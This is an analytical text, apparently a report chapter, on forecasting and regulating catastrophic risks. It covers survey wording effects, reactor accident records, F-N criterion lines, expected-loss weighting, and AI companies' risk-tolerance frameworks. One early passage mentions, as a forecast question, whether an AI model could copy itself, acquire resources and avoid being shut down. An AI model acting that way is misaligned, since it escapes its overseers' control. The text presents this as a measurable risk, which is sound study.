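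The institute also compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader therefore can't use the results to decide between the 1% and 6% estimates for extinction.

Karger had half expected this. In 2024 he told Rodriguez and Harris that people who disagreed about the risks had made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts, and outcomes can't distinguish between people who made the same prediction. His team's later project with worried and sceptical groups looked for near-term questions that would be more informative. On average, the answer to the best one would narrow the 25-point gap between the groups by only about one point by 2030.

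An example shows why the average is so small. One question was whether an independent body such as METR, which evaluates AI models, would conclude by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such a conclusion would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

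More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. Neither answer would settle how likely such a system is to kill anyone.

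### Percentages, odds and the wording of questions

A probability should not depend much on how someone asks for it. Karger's team surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median answers were close to those of the experts and superforecasters. The team then gave the same people a list of rare events and their probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X".

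| Extinction by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as odds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. By comparison, the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of six in their estimates of the risk of extinction from any cause. A government using the public's answers in a cost-benefit calculation could justify almost any level of spending by choosing the format.

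The team changed the format and added examples at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which had the larger effect. The examples clearly had some effect, because when the team removed the least likely ones in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger suggests that these people may be poor at judging small probabilities, or may be using the lowest available number to mean "very unlikely".

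People who answer in percentages may have the same problem in reverse, since they rarely give numbers below 1%. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%.

Questions with known answers can show which format produces more accurate estimates. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess is weak evidence, but by 2024 Pavel Atanasov had led a larger experiment with a few hundred people, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others.

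Such experiments could settle which format works best for risks with good statistics. Karger admits that extending the result to extinction is a leap. He proposes intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now, for which today's death rate is a less reliable guide. Repeating the odds experiment with experts and superforecasters would be a more direct test, but his team had not yet done this when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris. These groups are more used to probabilities and would probably change their answers less, but even a hundredfold drop in their estimates would greatly alter the headline figures.

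Small changes of wording also affect specialists. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Median | Mean |
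|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |

The time limit made little difference. Perhaps most researchers who worried about AI expected the danger within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the limit. The third row is harder to explain. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from advances in AI, so its probability can't be higher than the probability in the first row.

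Different people answered each question, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Many people choose either 5% or 10%, so a few more people choosing 10% can double the median. But chance is unlikely to explain the 3.2-point gap between the means. About 1,320 people answered the first question and about 660 answered the third. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, random assignment would typically produce a gap of about 1.2 points. Naming a specific way the disaster could happen probably made it easier to imagine.

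In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked a reworded version of the first question at a Harvard talk about the danger of AI, as reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the new wording told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They also had to choose from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". Kestin and Soares counted every answer in that range as 2.5%, so they would have recorded a belief that the odds were 1 in 30 million the same way as a belief that they were 4%.

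### Reactor accidents, predicted and observed

Some of engineers' estimates of accident risk can be checked against later experience. Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and the world's reactors have since run long enough for a rough comparison, though the result depends on which accidents one counts.

The Institution of Mechanical Engineers counted three accidents (Windscale in 1957, Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986) in 14,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,600 reactor-years. However, Windscale was a military reactor that made plutonium, and the 14,000 reactor-years are those of civil power stations. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan happened after this count. It melted three cores, so it can be counted as one accident or three. A wider list of accidents with core damage has eight in just over 15,000 reactor-years. The last column below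 gives the chance of at least as many accidents as each count if the true rate were Rasmussen's 1 per 20,000 reactor-years and accidents were independent.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | 2 | 14,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 16% |
| The same, plus Windscale | 3 | 14,000 | 1 in 4,700 | 3% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
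| The same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Wider list of core damage | 8 | 15,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.0001% |

The last two percentages are too low, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Using the other counts, the observed rate is about three to four times the prediction. That is within the factor of 5 that Rasmussen's team allowed, and is respectable for an estimate made before any of these power stations had melted down.

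Chernobyl is also the wrong reactor to compare with the estimate by Rasmussen's team, which covered American plants cooled by ordinary water. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with a graphite core. At the team's predicted rate, a hundred American reactors would have an 18% chance of at least one core melt in forty years, so Three Mile Island is only weak evidence that the estimate was too low. Restricting the comparison to similar reactors makes it fairer, but leaves so few accidents that it could hardly show the estimate to be wrong. Operators probably also learn from accidents, and if they do, a long-run average overstates the present danger.

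Critics think the whole method is biased. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, cites a finding by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette that statistical studies of accidents have "almost universally" shown that risk assessments give estimates that are far too low. It also quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana, who calls manufacturers' figures misleading. For instance, the French company Areva claimed one core-damage accident per 1.6 million reactor-years for its EPR design. After Fukushima, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that the accident data raised "natural questions" about the need for such assessments, but still called the assessments an important tool for the agency's decisions.

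Past accidents in older designs can't refute Areva's figure, and future experience won't confirm it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1.6 million, operators would need about 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident. The 436 reactors in the Institution's count would take 11,000 years to accumulate that many. The accident record can be used to detect a tenfold error in an estimate of 1 in 20,000, but it is almost useless for checking an estimate of one in a million.

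The comparison also covers only core melts, so it doesn't test the upper end of Rasmussen's curve, which covers accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. This limitation is worse for curves of human losses. Good predictions of common failures are some reason to trust the method, but the estimate for the largest losses also depends on steps that nobody has observed.

### Answers that can't all be right

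Readers can find some mistakes without waiting for any outcome, by checking answers against the consistency rules for P(x, T). If someone gives a 2% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction by the same date, at least one answer is wrong, because extinction is also a loss of at least a tenth. The errors in the two answers must add up to at least one percentage point, but readers can't tell from the rules which answer to change.

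Passing a consistency test does not show that answers are right. In Karger's survey of the public, the median for AI was below the median for all causes in both formats, as it should be, since all causes include AI. Yet the answers in the two formats differed by a factor of more than half a million.

Consistent answers may still be hard to believe. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports that 395 Americans gave median probabilities of extinction of 1% in 50 years, 5% in 100 years and 20% in 500 years. These probabilities rise with time, as they must to be consistent. Taken as one person's beliefs, they imply an average extinction risk of 0.02% a year for the first 50 years, 0.08% for the next 50 and 0.04% for the last 400. It seems more likely that people picked round numbers, although someone might have a reason to expect the risk to quadruple and then halve.

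Medians can also hide contradictions. If three forecasters give 5%, 9% and 12% for losing at least a tenth of humanity, and 1%, 2% and 15% for extinction in the same order, the medians of 9% and 2% are consistent. But the third forecaster's answers contradict each other, because extinction includes losing a tenth of humanity. To measure how often this happens, organisers have to ask each person about several thresholds and dates, then count the people whose answers conflict. They should do this before showing anyone their mistakes, because a survey form that rejects contradictory answers will make even people who are guessing look consistent.

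Repeated forecasts can be tested more strictly, by checking whether revisions follow a predictable pattern. They should not, because a forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to give later. If no catastrophe occurs and nothing else changes, the estimated probability of a catastrophe by a fixed date should fall as that date approaches. At a constant hazard rate, a 9% chance of catastrophe between 2022 and 2100 would fall to 4.6% halfway through.

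On Metaculus, the community's probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 rose from 30% in the summer of 2022 to 38% in 2023, and its probability of one caused by AI rose from 6% to 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten. A single rise does not prove bias, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared in between and different people may have been forecasting. But if the same panel's estimates rose year after year, readers would have good reason to think that its members were too slow to respond to evidence and that the current figure was still too low. Asking a panel the same questions regularly could reveal such a bias within a decade. It would not identify forecasters who started with the wrong probability and lowered it at the expected rate as time passed without a catastrophe.

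## How loss distributions are used in decisions

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can check. An exceedance curve helps, but they still have to weigh a small chance of a huge loss against a larger chance of a modest one, and decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit.

### Expected loss and heavier weights for larger losses

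The simplest rule is to minimise expected loss, which is the sum of each loss multiplied by its frequency. In the four-scenario example, expected loss is 0.007% of humanity a year, or about 560,000 people out of eight billion. This rule gives every death the same weight, however many people die. Preventing the certain deaths of 8 million people is therefore worth as much as removing a 1 in 500 chance that 4 billion die.

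Many people would give the larger disaster more weight. It could destroy the governments, hospitals and trade that survivors depend on, and it could prevent later generations from being born. An analyst can allow for this by raising the share of the population lost to a power above 1 before multiplying by the frequency. The next table uses a power of 1.5.

| Share lost | Annual frequency | Part of expected loss | Part of weighted loss |
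|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 0.002 | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 0.0003 | 42.9% | 50.3% |
| 50% | 0.00002 | 14.3% | 37.5% |

The two worst scenarios account for 57% of the expected loss and about 88% of the weighted loss. An official who used the weighted figures would move money from common disasters to rare ones, although both sets of figures use the same frequencies.

If the badness of a loss is the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.5, a tenfold larger loss is about 32 times as bad. A government that applied this rule would let 8 million people die for certain rather than run a 1 in 11,000 chance of losing 4 billion. The gamble kills about 360,000 people on average, so the government would accept about 22 times as many expected deaths to avoid the chance of losing 4 billion. Some people would defend that choice, but few would guess that an exponent of 1.5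 implies it.

The weighting also makes extinction only 2.8 times as bad as losing half of humanity. Someone who cares about future generations might think it thousands of times as bad, because the survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild. To express that view, an analyst has to give extinction a separate value. The total also depends on how the analyst counts events. Counting two overlapping plagues that each kill 1% of humanity as one event that kills 2% raises their combined weight by 41% but doesn't change the expected loss.

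### A "safe" bound that allowed 120 deaths

A probability that sounds negligible can imply a large expected loss, even when large losses are given no extra weight. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) examined the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. One team of physicists had calculated that ten years of experiments had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth, and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound". With six billion people alive, that bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. A bound of about 1 in 10,000 allowed up to 600,000. A second team at first wrote that this higher bound left "a comfortable margin of error", but removed the remark after Kent objected.

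Kent argues that no government would have approved the collider, whatever its value to physics, if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, perhaps through radiation. If 6 billion deaths are at least 6 billion times as bad as one, and society is averse to risk when lives are at stake, then a 2 in 100 million chance of killing all 6 billion people, an expected 120 deaths, is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

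Kent's argument is stronger, because de Rujula's objection would also rule out comparing a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a dollar with the same chance of losing a million dollars. But 120 was an upper bound on the expected deaths, not an estimate, and Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current physics is right. His argument shows that the bound alone couldn't justify the experiment, but not whether the physicists' theoretical arguments could.

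Kent also tried to work out an acceptable limit. British radiation policy did not accept a risk above about one in a million a year of an event that might kill five people. Scaling this to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Kent then estimates that the Earth could support another 10¹⁷ lives before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, and counting them would lower the limit to 10⁻²². Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, mentions a proposal by Bruce Tonn for a similar target, 10⁻²⁰ a year. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.)

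Nobody could show that an experiment met such a limit, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than the limit itself. Kent also concedes that a collider might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. The comparison with 120 deaths avoids both difficulties because it requires only a judgement that most people can make, about a death toll they would refuse even after counting the benefits.

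### Whether any risk is acceptable by itself

Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since nobody would take one without some benefit. People choose between options, each with its own costs, benefits and risk curve, and accept the risk that comes with the best one. The same curve could therefore be acceptable for a vaccine and unacceptable for a new kind of firework.

The first atomic bomb tests are an extreme case. According to an interview that Kent cites, the physicist Arthur Compton had decided to stop the tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. In a world of 2.3 billion people, that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was comparing the risk with the danger of losing a world war, and might well have set a lower limit for a peacetime experiment. (The physicist Hans Bethe later suggested that Compton had made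 up the figure.)

Dam engineers also consider risks and benefits together. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022) starts with the question of whether society will live with a structure's risk to secure its benefits.

The people who weigh the benefits often want the project to go ahead. The physicists who assessed the collider had no agreed risk limit to meet, so they could calculate a bound first and then decide that it was reassuring. Kent therefore wants society to agree on limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment. A limit set in advance can't take account of every benefit, but it is harder to adjust to suit a conclusion.

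### Criterion lines on F-N charts

Some regulators set limits on accident risk by drawing a line on an F-N chart, which plots the annual frequency of accidents that kill at least N people against N. Both axes are logarithmic. If a plant's curve rises above the line at any point, the regulator treats its risk as too high.

In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive described an accident that kills at least 50 people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts usually extend this point into a line with a slope of −1, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The Dutch line for hazardous plants has a slope of −2, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. The last row below extends both lines to the death of a tenth of humanity, far beyond the scale they were designed for.

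| Deaths, at least | British limit per year | Dutch limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 800 million | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 640 billion billion |

The limits differ by a factor of 100 at ten deaths and by a factor of 8 billion at 800 million deaths. Regulators chose the slopes for accidents that kill tens or hundreds of people, where the difference is manageable. Neither slope is a measure of how much society should fear the loss of a tenth of humanity.

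In Britain, even when a risk is below the intolerable level, the operator must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a court ruling in 1949, this has meant adopting each further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Operators can stop looking for improvements only when regulators consider the risk low enough to be broadly acceptable.

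In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued that anyone who decides by a criterion line will make incoherent choices, because the result depends only on where the FN-curve comes closest to the line or crosses it.

Two hypothetical plants show the problem under the Dutch line. The first has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 10 million a year. This is just over the limit, so the plant fails. The second has accidents that kill 10 people, with a frequency of 9 in a million a year, and accidents that kill 100, with a frequency of 0.9 in 10 million a year. It passes, although it kills nine times as many people on average. Dislike of large accidents can't explain this result, because the second plant is still worse when each accident is weighted by the square of its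 deaths.

The line can also lead an authority to contradict itself. Suppose one proposed plant has a 1.5 in 10 million annual chance of killing 100 people, and another has a 1.5 in a billion annual chance of killing 1,000. Both fail. Suppose a developer then offers to toss a coin to decide which one to build. Before the toss, the annual chance of killing at least 100 people is about 0.76 in 10 million, and the annual chance of killing at least 1,000 is 0.75 in a billion. The authority would approve this proposal, even though it would reject either plant on its own.

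Evans and Verlander preferred to compare expected disutility, a weighted loss such as the one found by raising each loss to the power of 1.5. If two plants both exceed a limit on this measure, choosing between them by coin toss must also exceed it.

Defenders of criterion lines reply that regulators use them as guides. Dutch authorities treat theirs as an "orientation value" and can approve a plant above it if they justify the decision. British inspectors examine the whole safety case, so they would notice that the second plant kills more people. This is a good reply for a line that only prompts closer scrutiny, but it doesn't help an organisation that promises to stop work automatically when it crosses the line.

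Lines for individual plants have another weakness that matters more for global risks. An operator whose plant exceeds its line can split the plant into two smaller sites that each fall below the line, without making anyone safer. Similarly, a hundred laboratories could each meet a limit on the chance of starting a pandemic while their combined risk was a hundred times the limit. A limit meant to protect humanity has to apply to the total risk, and someone then has to divide the allowed risk among laboratories, companies and countries.

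### Acting on an uncertain curve

All these rules assume that the decision-maker has one curve, but analysts often produce a family of them. In the earlier example, an analyst was unsure of the annual frequency of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. Suppose a programme would halve this frequency for $180 billion a year, and the government is willing to pay up to $1 million per death prevented.

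| Frequency used | Expected deaths prevented per year | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 in 10,000 | 80,000 | $2.3 million |
| Mean, 3 in 10,000 | 120,000 | $1.5 million |
| 90th percentile, 6.3 in 10,000 | 252,000 | $0.7 million |

The government would buy the programme if it used the 90th percentile but not if it used the mean. The mean is the right choice for someone who wants to minimise expected losses, since it already includes the chance that the frequency is very high, whereas the median doesn't reflect how high the frequency might be.

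A cautious regulator may prefer an upper percentile to the mean, especially if the company that benefits from a project also produced the estimate. But if officials use upper percentiles for every danger, they will spend most on the dangers they understand least, even where the mean risk is small. When a protective measure is itself dangerous, caution can also favour either using it or rejecting it. For example, if an official assessing a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere uses the 90th percentile for the harm from warming but the mean for the harm from the particles, the official tacitly favours spraying.

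When analysts can't agree on the probabilities, they can look for an option that does reasonably well under all the plausible ones. Barrett's figures illustrate this, although the paper itself chooses by average cost-effectiveness. It compares two measures. Spending $7.5 billion on tracking and redirecting asteroids would make impacts less frequent. Spending $1.8 trillion on a year's food for everyone would reduce deaths after an impact or a nuclear war. Both lower the exceedance probability at the threshold for a global catastrophe, the first by moving the curve down and the second by moving it to the left. The table gives the average reduction in the annual probability of catastrophe per trillion dollars.

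| Risks included | Asteroid tracking | Food stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, comets and nuclear war | 4 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| Asteroids and comets only | 4 in 100,000 | 0.2 in 100,000 |

If analysts disagree about whether a nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, asteroid tracking is the safer choice by this measure. It achieves 40% of the best available result if nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, and it is the best option if not. The stockpile would achieve only 5% of the best result in the second case.

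However, these ratios don't show the size of the programmes. With nuclear war included, the food stockpile would reduce the total annual probability by about 600 times as much as asteroid tracking, because it is a far larger project. A government worried about nuclear famine could reasonably buy asteroid tracking first and then start on the stockpile. Robust methods often lead to plans like this, in which officials start with measures that are useful under most assumptions and expand them as evidence arrives.

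### Paying to learn more

Officials can also pay for research before they choose, which is mainly worthwhile when the results could change their decision. To value this research in advance, analysts usually have to convert deaths into money. Published values for preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, so Barrett instead calculates how much less the same reduction in risk would cost if research revealed the best option.

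Barrett values research by how much it would save on reducing risk. Suppose the best plan before any research costs $100 billion and would lower the annual risk by 2 in a million. Research then shows that another plan would lower it by 1 in a million for $20 billion. At the first plan's rate, that reduction would have cost $50 billion, so the research has saved $30 billion. Barrett averages this saving over 10,000 simulated combinations of risks, costs and results. By this estimate, research that removed all uncertainty would be worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it.

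The stockpile is more cost-effective than asteroid tracking in about 80% of the simulations that include nuclear war, so research would usually confirm the choice officials would have made anyway. Asteroid tracking is better in 99.9% of the simulations that exclude nuclear war. Research can still be worth $400 million on average because a mistake in the remaining 0.1% would be extremely expensive. If all the value comes from those cases, it averages about $400 billion in each.

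Barrett calls the model illustrative. The amounts are upper limits on what research would be worth under the model's assumptions, because real studies never remove all uncertainty. The second result also depends on about ten of the 10,000 simulations, so a slightly different guess about the worst comets could change it a lot.

### When the tail dominates the calculation

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that extreme cases could dominate cost-benefit analysis. He assumed that scientists have too little data to rule out very high warming, so its probability falls slowly as the warming gets worse. He also assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get poorer.

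Suppose that each tenfold fall in income is ten times less likely than the one before, but makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. Each step then adds ten times as much to the expected value of that dollar as the step before, and the total is infinite. Taken literally, cost-benefit analysis would require people today to give up almost everything they have to provide a little more for a future in which they might be destitute. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". He concluded that economists who leave out the extremes, or treat them casually, can't trust the precise answers from their models.

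William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only if the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as income approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay any price to remove the smallest chance of an asteroid strike that left it with nothing, and no society behaves this way. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, a distribution with a thin tail can justify as much spending as one with a heavy tail.

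These replies remove the infinity, but someone still has to choose the limit. In the example, lowering the assumed minimum income from 1% to 0.1% of today's level makes the extra dollar about ten times as valuable, and no data can show which minimum is right. Unlimited spending is also impractical, because a government that owed it to climate change would owe it equally to pandemics and nuclear war.

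Weitzman's point applies to deaths in a milder form, because deaths can't exceed the number of people alive. With a Pareto distribution, losses between 10% and 100% of the population contribute more to the total than losses between 1% and 10% when the analyst raises severity to a power higher than the tail index.

| Tail index | Expected deaths (power of 1) | Weighted loss (power of 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
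| 0.63, the estimate for wars | 2.3 times as much | 7.4 times as much |
| 1 | the same | 3.2 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.3 times as much | the same |

For wars, the total therefore depends mainly on losses larger than almost any in the historical record. This conclusion follows from counting deaths equally and accepting the fitted curve, so an official can reach it without holding unusual values. But the official also has reason to be suspicious of it, since it comes from the part of the curve with the least evidence.

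### What AI developers say they will tolerate

Companies that develop advanced AI now publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each company begin by setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. The general form is "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". Where severity is hard to measure, the tolerance could instead be a probability for a described event, such as a 10% annual chance that someone uses a language model to damage critical infrastructure.

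The company would then convert the tolerance into measurements of what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. If a model passes a test of dangerous capabilities, for instance, the company might have to show that users can almost never get around its safeguards. For a given tolerance, a more capable model requires stronger safeguards, and a company that can't provide them has to stop.

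Campos and colleagues describe the ideal tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, but their example states the two separately. Stating them separately is better, because a likely small loss and an unlikely huge one can have the same product. Probability limits at several sizes of loss would set points on an exceedance curve.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set risk tolerances for AI through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Until regulators set tolerances for AI, Campos and colleagues want companies to publish their own. A company that doesn't publish one still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see that level.

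*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) checked the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. No company stated a risk tolerance that combined a probability with a severity. Most companies scored below 10% for defining their tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, mainly for describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent.

Two companies gave figures for severity. xAI set its threshold at "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from attacks with weapons of mass destruction or on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither stated what probability of such harm it would accept, so each specified x but not P(x, T). Because both definitions treat deaths and financial damage as alternatives, they also imply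 a dollar equivalent per death, which is $10 million for xAI and something like $100 million for OpenAI.

The low scores are partly due to the criteria. Stelling and colleagues based them on the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which was published by SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and colleagues work. They also assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. But anyone can check the central finding by looking for a probability in the companies' documents.

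Stelling and colleagues found another weakness, in clauses about competitors. Under its framework, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company had already released a dangerous model without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. This could be reasonable for one company, but if several companies reason this way, the total risk can grow while each considers its own share acceptable. The hundred laboratories have the same problem, and only a limit on the total risk would solve it.

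The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lets companies set their own limit on acceptable risk. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, but may do so in words. It must also define measurable levels of risk, usually in terms of a model's capabilities, and explain how it will decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must take further measures before it continues.

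California's law SB-53 could discourage companies from choosing a precise risk threshold. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. A prosecutor could more easily show that a company broke a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 100,000 a year than a promise to keep it "acceptable".

### Comparing expert forecasts with tolerability limits

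In the Delphi study, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Saeri and colleagues wrote that "many" risk-governance frameworks would class this as intolerable. MIT's public page replaced "many" with "most established". MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), described AI risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds" and quoted co-author Neil Thompson's comparison with nuclear power and aviation.

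The paper supports its claim with two documents about dams. One is a set of guidelines from the Bureau of Reclamation, an American agency that manages dams. Its engineers work with the annual probability that a dam will fail and the expected number of deaths per year. The Delphi figures cover five years instead of one, and a worldwide category of risk instead of a single dam. The most important difference is that an outcome could count as catastrophic in the Delphi figures because of deaths, financial losses or harm to democracy.

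An analyst can correct for the first difference by converting 10% over five years to about 2.1% a year, but no similar conversion corrects for the last one. If the 10% referred only to outcomes that kill exactly a million people, the expected loss would be 20,000 deaths a year. If it referred only to fraud that cost $100 billion, the expected loss of life might be close to zero, and a limit on deaths would be irrelevant. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that 10% is a reference level for comparing the risks, "not an objective threshold".

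The conclusion may still be right for some of the 18 risks because the gap is so large. The British line, extended to a million deaths, allows a frequency of 1 in 100 million a year. If only a thousandth of the 2.1% were for outcomes that kill a million people, the risk would be about 2,000 times that limit. A share that large is plausible for AI-enabled weapons, but much less clearly so for inequality and unemployment, where experts may have been thinking mainly of money.

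The forecasting panels provide a better comparison because they forecast deaths. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.01% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. Superforecasters were the most optimistic of the groups compared earlier, but their figure still implies at least 80,000 expected deaths, or around 10,000 a year. No regulator would license a chemical plant with that expected death toll. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 0.08% chance by 2030 even with slow progress, which implies at least 640,000 expected deaths in about four and a half years.

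Anyone who accepts even the lowest of these forecasts should therefore want a strong justification for the risk, despite the mismatch of units in the Delphi study. But the forecasts are beliefs about an unprecedented event, whereas an engineer can support many of the numbers in a dam's safety case with records of similar structures. A sceptic can accept the calculation that leads from 0.01% to 80,000 deaths but reject the 0.01% estimate itself.

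A regulator who accepted the forecasts would next have to decide which safeguards are worth their cost. The Delphi study can't settle this, because its experts considered "pragmatic" measures without specifying them, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask what any measure would cost or how well it would work. Under the British rule, a measure's cost and effectiveness determine how far a company must reduce a risk. Knowing them would also show whether the cost of slowing development is grossly disproportionate to the danger, or whether slowing down is an inexpensive way to avoid it.
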